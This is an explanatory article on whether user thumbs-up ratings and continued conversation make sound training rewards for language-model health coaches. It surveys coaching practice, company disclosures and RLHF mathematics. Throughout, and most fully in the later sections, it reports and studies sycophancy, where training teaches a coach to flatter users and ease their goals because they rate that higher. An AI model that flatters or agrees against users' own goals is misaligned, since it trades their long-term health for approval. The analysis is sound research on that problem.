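# User satisfaction ratings as training rewards for language-model health coaches

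## Health coaching by language model and the idea of a reward

A language-model health coach is a chatbot that helps a person set and keep health goals, such as walking more or getting to bed earlier, without diagnosing or treating illness. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. People talk to these coaches about exercise, sleep, food and stress, and the companies that run them can collect signs of approval. A user rating is the user's judgement of a reply or a session, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a short survey. Conversation continuation is whether the user sends another message or comes back, which a company may also treat as approval.

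Either signal can become a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The worry is that people may rate a coach highly for being warm and agreeing with them, even though a new habit may depend on someone noticing when they skip it. There is little public evidence that any company has trained a commercial health coach directly on user ratings, and much of the case for this worry rests on how such training has affected general-purpose chatbots.

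### What a health coach does

Human coaching is the standard of comparison. *Integrating mind-body processes and motivational interviewing in health coaching* (Wolever and Weinand, 2025) describes the sequence that Vanderbilt University's coaching programme teaches. The first one or two sessions usually run for 60 to 90 minutes. The client scores nine areas of health and well-being from 1 to 10, imagines what a better state would be like, and picks a goal for the whole course of coaching. The coach helps turn that goal into something the client controls, so that "feel less stressed" becomes a particular routine. Six to nine shorter sessions usually follow, each ending with a small action step for the next week or two. Before settling on a step, the client names likely obstacles, decides how to track it, and rates their confidence of doing it from 1 to 10. If the rating is below 7, the coach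 and client discuss what would raise it. In the last session, the client reviews what worked and names the warning signs that would mean they need more help to stay on track.

Between sessions, the client works on the step and records it without the coach. The client is still accountable to the coach during that week, meaning that they expect to have to report on what they agreed. Each follow-up session therefore opens with a check-in, with the client's permission. If the client did not do the step, the coach acknowledges the obstacle and then asks what the client learned from it. The National Board for Health and Wellness Coaching, which guides credentialing in the United States, likewise describes the coach in its *Scope of Practice* (2026) as an "accountability partner, not director".

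Prospective users ask for this too. For *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential clients before building a research chatbot at Stanford. One interviewee, who had nobody else to hold them accountable, liked the idea of a chatbot pointing out that they had taken only 7,000 steps and were sitting down.

Health coaching does not include therapy or medical advice. Under the NBHWC rules, a coach acting alone does not diagnose, interpret medical data, prescribe, write meal plans, prescribe exercise or give psychological treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy. A coach may help a client carry out a doctor's or physiotherapist's plan when working under that professional's licence. The 2016 job analysis *Advancing a new evidence-based professional in health care* also excludes people who only phone patients to remind them about medicines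 and appointments. But no law protects the title "health and wellness coach", as Wolever and Weinand complain. Even researchers apply it to programmes that mostly teach or advise, and software makers use the word "coach" at least as loosely.

### Motivational interviewing and a missed walk

Most models of health coaching borrow from motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. MI starts from the observation that people who have not changed are often ambivalent, and express both change talk (statements in favour of changing) and sustain talk (statements in favour of staying the same). An MI counsellor tries to bring out more change talk and avoids reinforcing sustain talk.

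Some evidence supports this. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual for addiction counsellors, cites studies that link more sustain talk in sessions to worse outcomes and more change talk to better ones. These are associations from work on alcohol and drugs, and clients who were going to succeed anyway might simply talk more hopefully. The manual also warns that arguing for change can create discord with the client, but makes equally clear that accepting a client does not mean agreeing with everything the client says.

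In an invented example, Dana wants to climb the hill to her daughter's house without stopping. She and her chatbot coach have agreed that she will walk for twenty minutes after work on Tuesdays and Thursdays. On Friday she writes: "I didn't do yesterday's walk. Work was awful and I just wanted the sofa. Tuesday's was nice, I slept better after it. Maybe two a week is too much for me." The remarks about work, the sofa and two walks being too much are sustain talk. The remark about sleeping better is change talk, which would be easy to miss.

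One coach lowers the goal in its reply: "That sounds exhausting, and resting was the right call. You're doing really well. Let's make it one walk a week, whenever you feel up to it."

Another coach reviews the goal and replies, "Work exhausted you yesterday, and you also slept better after Tuesday's walk. What made that walk possible? You said you wanted to get up that hill without stopping. What would help on a day like yesterday? Shall we look at how Thursday went when we talk next Friday?"

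Both replies are kind. The easing reply turns Dana's sustain talk into the new plan, and because "whenever you feel up to it" names no day, she has nothing to report on. The reviewing reply repeats her change talk, compares the missed walk with her own goal, and sets a day to talk about it. It contains a challenge, meaning a coach's move that points out a gap between the client's goal and behaviour or asks for more than the client offered. A challenge need not be harsh. Wolever and Weinand treat drawing attention to the gap between a client's present behaviour and values as a core process of motivational interviewing (MI), whereas the usual coding manuals count open confrontation against a counsellor. Researchers use these manuals to score MI fidelity, which is how closely a conversation follows MI.

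Easing the goal is sometimes right, because an action step has to feel realistic to the client, and two walks may be too many for Dana. The coach's mistake in the easing reply was to shrink the goal before finding out anything about Thursday. Doing this habitually because users like it is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts or their own goals do not warrant it.

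Dana might rate either reply higher, since people can want both. A thumbs-up button records what people want in the moment, which may differ from what they ask for at other times. A participant who tried the Stanford chatbot told Jörke and colleagues that they were asking for someone "like a taskmaster" to point out what they had not done, but added that in the moment, when they already felt they had fallen short, "you would want this kindness".

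### How a model is trained, and what a prompt can do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which turn text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights a little each time to make the word that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and after that on human preferences. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that these preferences often come from data workers, who rank the model's outputs and so define what it comes to favour. Users of a coaching app could supply the same kind of judgements by tapping thumbs-up or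 thumbs-down.

The reward enters at this last stage. Suppose the model answers Dana's message with the easing reply half the time and the reviewing reply half the time, and users give them average scores of 0.9 and 0.6 (invented numbers). Training adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring reply more probable, then samples new replies and repeats. Since the same weights produce every answer, the change can spread to replies about skipped meals and late nights that nobody has rated. Whether Dana walked the following Thursday affects training only if someone measures it and includes it in the reward.

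Users rate only a fraction of the replies they read, so developers can train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a reply would get and use it to score new replies. Or they can use a preference optimisation method, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the coach on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely.

Prompting, by contrast, steers a model's replies without changing its weights. A prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, such as an instruction to ask about last week's walk before suggesting anything new. If the developer deletes it, its effect is gone. Jörke and colleagues built GPTCoach entirely by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4. With ordinary prompting, the model strayed from the structure of a coaching session and kept giving unsolicited advice. The team then split the work into three chains of prompts.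 The first tracks the topic and determines when to move on. The second selects one of eleven counselling strategies before the model writes its reply, including "raise concern", which means pointing out a possible problem with the client's plan. The third checks whether the reply should draw on the user's wearable data.

A developer can therefore ask a model in plain English to challenge users. The trouble Jörke and colleagues had with GPT-4 also shows that a prompt has to counteract whatever tendencies earlier training left in the model. A coach that has never been trained on its own users' ratings may still have inherited a tendency to agree from the underlying model. Jörke and colleagues did not try further training, because prompting worked well enough in their pilots and training would have needed a dataset of expert annotations, which is expensive to make. A company with a thumbs-up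 button collects a cheap substitute from its users every day.

### From scripted coaches to consumer products

Chatbots are about sixty years old. Early ones, such as ELIZA, matched patterns in what the user typed and answered from a script (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*). Coaching chatbots worked in a similar way for a long time, choosing every reply from a list that someone had prepared. Timothy Bickmore and colleagues argued for automated health counselling as a way to avoid the cost of human counsellors, and later systems ran short scripted dialogues that prompted people to reflect on their activity data.

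That made them stiff but also persistent, which matters in Dana's case. Jörke and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues that compared a scripted coach with human coaches for patients with type 2 diabetes. The humans were better at expressing empathy and tailoring their support, while the scripted coach was more persistent and consistent. If a script includes a question about Thursday's walk, the user will keep getting that question, even if they don't enjoy it, until a programmer removes it.

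Language models write each reply afresh, and general-purpose ones became widely available in late 2022. The first coaches built on them, from 2023, relied mainly on prompting. Researchers gave the model examples of good coaching, or generated several candidate replies and ranked them. Commercial coaches appeared too, including one from the wristband maker WHOOP. In 2024 GPTCoach came closer to professional coaching. It carried out the opening conversation of Active Choices, a Stanford counselling programme backed by clinical evidence, and human coders rated its fidelity to motivational interviewing favourably. The full programme continues with shorter contacts every few weeks for six months or more. GPTCoach's 16 participants had one session each, so the study could not test follow-up, such as asking about a missed walk.

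By 2026 the largest technology companies had entered the market. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January and opened it to American adults on 23 July, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that it reached Android phones in November. Google's coach left its preview in May. Apple followed in November with a chatbot that is formally a research study, open to 200,000 people in the United States. Apple promises not to train AI models on participants' responses, according to TechRadar's *Apple launches first-of-its-kind AI health app*. OpenAI said that 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. *Google's plan to win the AI health race?* (Eadicicco, 2026) repeats that figure and cites a survey in which one in four American adults said they used AI for healthcare research or advice.

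Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all say their products are not intended for medical use, but such products do things that the American board does not allow a human coach to do alone. Apple's app builds exercise and meal plans, and Google's summarises trends in laboratory results, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice*. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) credits models with expert-level performance in interpreting sleep and fitness data from wearables. A user can judge fairly soon whether an explanation of last night's sleep was clear, but it is much harder to judge on the spot whether a question about Thursday was useful.

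### Ratings now, behaviour later

The outcome that matters most for a habit is behaviour maintenance, which means keeping up a changed behaviour for months after the first effort, commonly six or more. Even human coaches find this hard to measure. Wolever and Weinand note that an engagement often lasts three to six months, and that insurers and other payers often set its length for non-scientific reasons. Dana's coach may well have moved on to other clients before anyone could tell whether she had kept up her walks.

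A surrogate outcome is an early, easy measurement used in place of a later one that matters more. Doctors monitor blood pressure, for example, because a stroke may be decades away. A surrogate is a safe target only if the actions that improve it also improve the later outcome. User ratings are a reasonable surrogate because people abandon coaches they dislike, and a coach can't help people who don't use it. But Potel and Kumashiro cite a study of human coaching that gives some reason for doubt. Clients' satisfaction with the coaching relationship did not predict success, although a coach's resemblance to the client's ideal did, and goal-focused relationships were associated with the best results twelve weeks later. One study of human coaches cannot establish whether satisfaction predicts success with chatbots, and twelve weeks is still well short of six months.

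Dana gives the coach's reply a thumbs-up within seconds, but it takes months to find out whether she is still walking, if anyone checks. What is lost when her thumbs-up is used as a substitute for that outcome?

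## What feedback coaching apps collect and where it goes

Dana's thumbs-up is only the fastest of several signals that a coaching app can collect from her, and each signal leaves some people out.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it records | Who does not give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Seconds after a reply | Whether the user liked that reply | Most readers, especially those who skim |
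| Next message | Seconds to hours | That the user had more to type, out of interest, confusion or annoyance | People who got what they needed, and people who gave up |
| Star rating | End of a chat | An overall impression | People who closed the app halfway through |
| Session survey | After a session or trial | Answers to the questions the company chose | Busy people, and people who have already left |
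| Return visit | Days or weeks | That the app is still useful, or that a notification worked | People who now manage alone, and people who quit |
| Renewed subscription | A month or a year | That the whole package seems worth the price, or that the user forgot to cancel | Anyone on a free plan |

If Dana gets so used to her walks that she no longer needs a coach, she will stop sending messages. Someone who gave up in the second week will also stop, so the two users will look the same in the data if an app counts only messages and visits.

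The app's design also affects these counts. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes a coach that Google was developing. When a reply didn't contain a follow-up question, the model suggested up to three questions the user could ask next. This probably helped people who were unsure what to ask, but it would also tend to produce more messages, however good the answer had been.

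Some makers treat conversation itself as a good sign. Sofia Strömmer, a behavioural scientist at the smart-ring maker Oura, says members benefit most from its Advisor chatbot when they are willing to talk with it. That may be true, but people who are already keen to change may also be more inclined to chat.

### Five routes into the product

Suppose Dana gives a thumbs-down to the reply that asked about Thursday. The company could use it in five ways:

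- Bug fixing: someone reads the chat, finds that the coach had the wrong day for her walk, and corrects the error. Adding a feature that users keep requesting belongs here too.
- Prompt changes: after enough similar complaints, a developer adds an instruction to ask fewer questions about missed workouts.
- Choosing between versions: the company gives different users different versions of the coach and keeps the one that gets more thumbs-up.
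- Training data: the model learns from the conversation, perhaps after an expert has written a better reply.
- Direct reward: training uses the rating itself as the reward.

Someone fixing a bug has to decide whether Dana's complaint was fair. If her rating is used directly as a training reward, nobody has to make that judgment, and her thumbs-down counts against asking about Thursday even if the question would have helped her. Choosing between versions can have a similar effect without any training. If the company keeps the better-liked version every month, the coach will gradually come to suit the people who rate it, even if the company has promised not to train on users' chats.

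### Google's coach, from experiment to launch

Google has published more than most makers about how it built its coach. The coach grew out of Fitbit Insights explorer, an experiment that ran from October 2024 to February 2025 for American adults with a Fitbit Premium subscription and an Android phone. Winslow and colleagues report that 15,900 people enrolled, 13,300 used it and 10,600 continued after their first try. Google gathered opinions through 383 surveys, 30 interviews and 20 diaries. Even if each came from a different person, they covered only about 3% of users, all of whom had volunteered to test experimental features.

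These users liked seeing trends and graphs, and disliked answers that repeated what the app already showed them. They were also dissatisfied that the chatbot forgot earlier conversations, so Google gave the next version a memory. Here feedback improved the coach in a way that matters for accountability, because a coach has to remember what Dana agreed to in order to ask her about it.

Google opened a public preview of its Gemini-based health coach on 28 October 2025, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons on nearly every screen, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini-based health coach preview for Fitbit and Pixel Watch* (2025). By May 2026, more than 500,000 preview users had submitted over a million pieces of feedback, Android Authority reports. That is about two per user in six months, though some users probably gave feedback often and many never rated anything. The total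 doesn't separate thumbs ratings from written comments.

Users may give a thumbs-up to influence what the coach sends next rather than to rate what they have just read. In *Hands on with Fitbit's personal health coach*, a post on Google's own blog, McHugh-Johnson (2025) describes using a thumbs-up to ask for more unprompted insights of the same kind.

When the coach launched globally on 19 May, Google said it had invested heavily in quality and personalisation because of user feedback. It had rebuilt the most-requested missing features, including nutrition and cycle tracking, and made chats "more succinct and conversational". For the rebuilt features, Google plainly used feedback for bug fixing. The shorter chats could have come from a new prompt or from training, and Google doesn't specify which.

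The evidence about prompts is better for earlier stages of development. Winslow and colleagues compared versions of the system prompt side by side to improve the length, tone and style of replies, using feedback from focus groups and evaluation teams. Patel and Thng (2025) likewise explain in *How we are building the personal health coach* that Google's evaluations inform the coach's system instructions. Google has therefore documented changing prompts and choosing between versions based on the judgments of test groups and evaluators, but it has not described choosing a version by counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

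According to Google's *FAQs on privacy*, the company does not train the underlying models on people's chats with the coach unless they agree to take part in research. If they agree, it trains on their interactions, and the research data may include their feedback. Separately, when someone submits feedback on a chat, trained reviewers may read and annotate it and look at related health data. Google does not say whether any rating in the research data serves as a reward.

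### What SHARP measures

Google evaluates the coach with the SHARP framework, which stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Winslow and colleagues describe an evaluation in which 18 generalist raters judged whether replies were helpful, accurate, relevant and personal, while 15 physicians and scientists judged safety and medical accuracy. Patel and Thng report a total of over a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of work by October 2025. The annotations came from evaluators and are separate from the million pieces of feedback that preview users sent in.

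The evaluators needed a lot of guidance to rate consistently. Winslow and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median was 0.05 without written guidelines and 0.75 with them. Dana gets no guidelines when she taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so there is little reason to assume that her thumbs-up means the same as another user's.

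SHARP comes closest to assessing behaviour in its helpfulness category. Winslow and colleagues include "motivation" there, which they define as a reply's ability to encourage engagement, action or a change of perspective. But they list no question about motivation for the raters, and leave it out of their list of completed evaluations. They did evaluate actionability, which is whether a reply gives clear next steps that someone could follow. Raters also judged whether the reply made a recommendation that could improve the user's health or knowledge, and whether its tone suited the message. The reply that cut Dana's goal to one walk a week might well pass all three checks.

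None of the published measures covers whether a user followed a recommendation. Google has much of the data it would need to measure this, since the expanded coach could read users' exercise sessions and progress towards weekly goals. Patel and Thng write that the framework incorporates the coach's "real-world performance", which could include users' behaviour, but they don't define the term.

Even the connection between SHARP and user satisfaction is uncertain. Winslow and colleagues say that it still needs testing whether replies that score well for helpfulness also lead to satisfied, engaged users. A high SHARP score is therefore some evidence that a reply is safe and sensible, but it doesn't show whether the reply makes users more active.

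### The people who stopped reading

The coach's first summer showed that even a large amount of feedback can miss a lot. Google Health had replaced the Fitbit app in May, and by July people were complaining on Reddit and Google's support forum about long, unprompted AI commentary among their fitness statistics. Some said that downvoting the advice or asking the coach to stop made no difference, according to Android Authority's *Google Health could finally fix its most annoying feature* (2026). TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reported that in August Google began releasing an option to hide the coach's insights from the main screen.

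Google announced more succinct chats in May, after a million pieces of feedback, but two months later people were complaining on forums about walls of text. Their posts can't establish how many users were annoyed. One likely reason for the complaints is that preview users had chosen to try an AI coach, whereas many later subscribers had just opened their fitness app.

Some annoyed users did leave ratings. But someone who downvotes and sees no change has little reason to do it again, and someone who scrolls past the advice leaves no rating. Engadget's *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*, a guide from November, warns that users may eventually realise they ignore the insights more than they read them. These users may still keep paying, because the subscription also includes sleep scores and other features.

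The option to hide the coach gives Google a new but crude signal, because it doesn't distinguish people who found the messages too long from people who disliked hearing about a missed workout. Most of the reported complaints were about length, repetition and intrusion, and Google had good reason to act on them. But this is difficult for a coach like Dana's, because she didn't ask for its question about Thursday either.

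### What OpenAI, WHOOP and Oura disclose

In January 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT's separate Health space. It then found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that space. In July it responded with a redesign that let people use their connected health data in any chat (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI still promised not to train on conversations that used this data, whatever the user's settings.

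By late November that promise had weakened. Under OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the synced records themselves are still not used for training, but a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" now determines whether conversations that refer to them can be. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reported the same condition on 25 November. The setting is on by default for personal accounts, according to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*. If Dana connected her step count and told ChatGPT about Thursday, OpenAI could use the conversation for training unless she had switched the setting off.

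OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. This applies to ChatGPT in general. The page doesn't mention health chats, so it is unclear whether they are exempt.

Companies can use a conversation for training without using the user's opinion of it. Tom's Guide, drawing on an investigation by 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and score four possible replies from 1 to 7. Their instructions are to flag excessive flattery and penalise endings that bait the user into continuing. For health, OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians on scenarios and scoring criteria. The contractors and physicians may have blind spots of their own, but they aren't judging replies about their own lapses, such as a skipped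 walk.

WHOOP discloses less. Its coach runs on another company's model, and WHOOP's privacy policy, updated in April 2026, bars that company from training on members' metrics, such as sleep and recovery scores. WHOOP may collect members' feedback and record which screens they view and for how long. Its staff may also gather information about members' experience with the coach to assess and improve it, but the policy doesn't specify how they improve it. Elsewhere, WHOOP promises not to access conversations without consent, which would limit what staff could learn from a bad conversation.

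Oura credits members' feedback during testing for several Advisor features. In its survey, 83% of members found the answers reliable, and over half reported that Advisor helped them turn insights into actions with tangible benefits. The second result does cover action, but it is self-reported. Oura has also fine-tuned a women's health model, meaning it trained an existing model further, but has not disclosed whether the training data included members' chats or ratings.

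Oura also collects something closer to a record of behaviour. In November 2026 it began introducing plans of up to seven days, in which members tap Yes or No to report whether they did what they had chosen. At the end, Advisor asks how the plan felt and, if there is enough data, shows any change in the ring's measurements. A "No" from Dana on Thursday would be more informative than a thumbs-up on Friday, but Oura doesn't say whether it uses these answers to improve Advisor.

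In the table below, "documented" means the company has described using some form of user or tester feedback in that way. "Possible" means the company has published nothing that confirms or rules out that use.

| Route | Google Health Coach | Health in ChatGPT | WHOOP Coach | Oura Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing and new features | Documented | Documented | Possible | Documented |
| Prompt changes | Documented with test groups | Possible | Possible | Possible |
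| Choosing between versions | Documented with test groups; possible with thumbs | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Training data | Documented, with research consent | Permitted, depending on the user's setting | Possible | Possible |
| Direct reward | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

There is no documented case of a health coach being trained with user ratings directly as a reward, but this is only weak evidence that nobody does it. Privacy notices cover what a company may do with people's data, and companies seldom publish the details of their training. At least one of these companies has tried the method on a general model. In 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a ChatGPT model.

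## How a rating or a continued conversation becomes a training objective

Training on thumbs-up votes usually means fitting a reward model to the votes, then adjusting the chatbot until its replies score well on that model. Meta and Chai Research, a maker of companion chatbots, have described using such signals in products that people use largely for conversation, and the same mathematics would apply to a health coach.

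### From votes to scores

Suppose a coaching company has a log of replies, each with the conversation that led up to it and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number, a score s, in place of the next word. The logistic formula turns that score into a probability:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The reward model's score translates into a predicted probability, P, that the user will give a thumbs-up. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 1.39 means 80%. The training penalty is −log P if the user gave a thumbs-up and −log(1 − P) if the user gave a thumbs-down. For a prediction of 80%, the penalty is 0.22 after a thumbs-up and 1.61 after a thumbs-down. Over many votes, the total penalty is smallest when P matches the share of such replies that get a thumbs-up.

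Other developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(sA) / (e^(sA) + e^(sB))

If 60 of 100 people prefer the reply that cut Dana's goal to the one that asked about Thursday, the first reply's score should be higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores would not change the predicted choices.

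Pairwise comparisons have an advantage over single votes because both replies answer the same message. When a user votes on a single reply, the votes on other kinds of reply come from people in other situations. If a coach mostly makes goals easier for people who already like it, their goodwill may raise the ratings of those replies, and the reward model may learn to favor easier goals as a result.

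Meta used both formulas for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes logistic models that predicted users' behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes, and Bradley-Terry models that predicted trained annotators' choices. Meta made the annotators' choices the main reward because the users' signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

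### From scores to a changed model

The obvious next step is to make high-scoring replies as probable as possible. But a reward model is only reliable for replies like those it has seen, and a chatbot that chases the score without limit can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise:

average reward − β × KL

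KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the new model's replies, of log(new probability / old probability). It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. β sets how heavily training penalizes change, so a small β allows a large change.

With only two possible replies, ordinary calculus gives the answer. Setting the derivative to zero shows that training multiplies the odds of the better-scoring reply by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. For any number of replies, the solution is:

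new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are too many possible replies to apply this formula directly to a language model, so training approximates it through thousands of small rounds of sampling replies and scoring them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the solution to write the reward as β × log(new probability / old probability) plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given message. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only the probabilities of the two replies, so a developer can train the chatbot on pairs without building a separate reward model.

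### An invented coach

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that when users report a missed workout, a coach eases the goal in 60% of its replies and leaves it unchanged in 40%. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the replies that ease the goal and 70% of those that leave it unchanged, and the company uses these rates as the reward. Each user has one such conversation. Twelve weeks later, 35% of the users whose goal the coach eased are still exercising as planned, compared with 50% of those whose goal it left unchanged.

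| | Replies that ease the goal | Thumbs-up rate | Still exercising at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| β = 0.1 | 80% | 78% | 38% |
| β = 0.05 | 92% | 79% | 36% |
| β = 0.02 | 99.6% | 80% | 35% |

At β = 0.05, for example, the gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of easing by e², or about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 to about 11. Most users liked both kinds of reply, but the ten-point difference in approval cuts the share of the less popular kind from 40% to about 8%. The company would see its approval rate rise by three points, but would not see the five-point fall in adherence unless it measured adherence.

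The result depends on the assumed ratings and on how often the coach eased the goal before training. If users instead rated holding the goal at 80% and easing it at 70%, the same training at β = 0.05 would cut easing from 60% of replies to 17%. Under the original ratings, a coach that initially eased the goal in only 1% of replies would reach about 7%.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If the company used the logistic scores (1.39 and 0.85) instead of the thumbs-up rates, β = 0.1 would push easing to 99.7%.

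### Traits that grow along with the reward

The company in this example never asked for easier goals. Easing grew because it went together with thumbs-up, and the same would happen to any other trait of the replies that did so, such as exclamation marks or praise. When training has changed the model only a little, the growth of a trait is approximately:

change in trait = covariance of trait and reward / β

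Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across the starting model's possible replies to the same message. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, it equals p × (1 − p) × gap, where p is the share of replies with the trait and gap is how much more reward those replies receive on average than the rest. For easing, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.024. With a heavy penalty of β = 1, the rule predicts a rise from 60% to 62.4%, almost exactly the full formula's result. At β = 0.05 it predicts an impossible 108%, so it is a guide only to the first part of the change.

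Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on a small language model in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered reward models to reward features such as headings and bulleted lists more or less, calculated the covariances, and fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes on which they were consistent, and explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 training steps. β affected a feature's growth only later in training. The features levelled off before reaching the theoretical optimum, so a real coach trained at β = 0.05 might well stop short of 92%.

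Wang and colleagues' forecasts of quality were less durable. They could predict which altered reward models would produce the widest gap between the reward and stronger judges' assessments, but by step 200 the order had largely reversed. For three ordinary upgrades of the reward model, the predicted order held. A coaching company could use the same method to check in advance whether a new reward favours easing, though a good result in a short trial run would not guarantee one in a longer run.

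A model can learn to agree with users even if the reward is perfectly accurate. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it ended up ignoring them. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so the model gained nothing by following it. A coach whose users are usually right about what they can manage might learn to agree with them for the same reason.

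### A penalty for agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards learned from people's preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the covariance rule to agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases agreement on a given message exactly when the average of e^(reward/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. If training is light, comparing the average rewards is enough.

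Since the reward comes from raters, Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons in which one reply agrees with the error and the other corrects it. Agreement can win most of these comparisons and still earn less reward on average. This happens if raters slightly prefer most agreeing replies but overwhelmingly reject a few, whose very low scores lower the average.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took quiz questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. They generated 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each question, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Some of the difference in scores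 may reflect style, because the instructions that produced the agreeing replies could also have made them more encouraging. Unlike the quiz questions, Dana's question about whether two walks a week are too many has no answer key.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the message themselves, because they may hold the mistaken belief it expresses. They did not test this, but it would apply directly to coaching apps, where the person who taps thumbs-up nearly always wrote the message.

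They propose to correct the reward by subtracting a penalty λ from every reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is:

λ = β × log(M1 / M0)

M1 is the average of e^(reward/β) among agreeing replies, and M0 is the same average among correcting replies. (This β is the inverse of the one Shapira and colleagues use.) If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. Among all the models that agree no more than the starting model did, this correction gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training, so it preserves as much as possible of what else the model learned from the ratings.

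For the invented coach, if every eased goal counts as unwarranted agreement, λ is 0.10 at any β. This equals the advantage easing had, so the correction holds the rate of easing at 60% but does not lower it.

Shapira and colleagues proved this result without training a model on the corrected reward, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty did reduce sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect reliably enough to penalise, especially in a coach, because a smaller goal is sometimes the right one. Penalising every smaller goal would train the coach to hold people to plans they cannot keep.

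### Longer chats at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used continued conversation as a reward. The researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and trained reward models on up to 24 million logged replies. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply.

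Each time a user wrote something, Chai's chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot's weights did not change, but this selection can change behaviour as much as training does. If the invented coach drafted four replies and the reward model always scored easing above holding, users would see a holding reply only when all four drafts held the goal. Easing would rise from 60% to 97%, even if the scores differed only slightly, because this method uses only the ranking.

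The best version lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A month-long test with new users gave a more complicated picture:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three, rewarding continuation lengthened chats the most and brought back the fewest people. The margins of error on the return figures were about 4.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper still has "X%" where some results should be, so its details warrant some caution.

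*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found a similar split, in which people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and some people may have been curious enough for one long session but no more. But it is another reason not to treat a long chat and a return visit as the same kind of approval.

Star ratings were less useful to Chai. The app asked for them on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so most of the information was in the rare low ratings. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted whether it would get at least three lengthened chats by about 10%.

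Factors other than a reply's content also affect whether users continue a conversation. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Chai still kept engagement as its main objective in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), with retention as a second measure.

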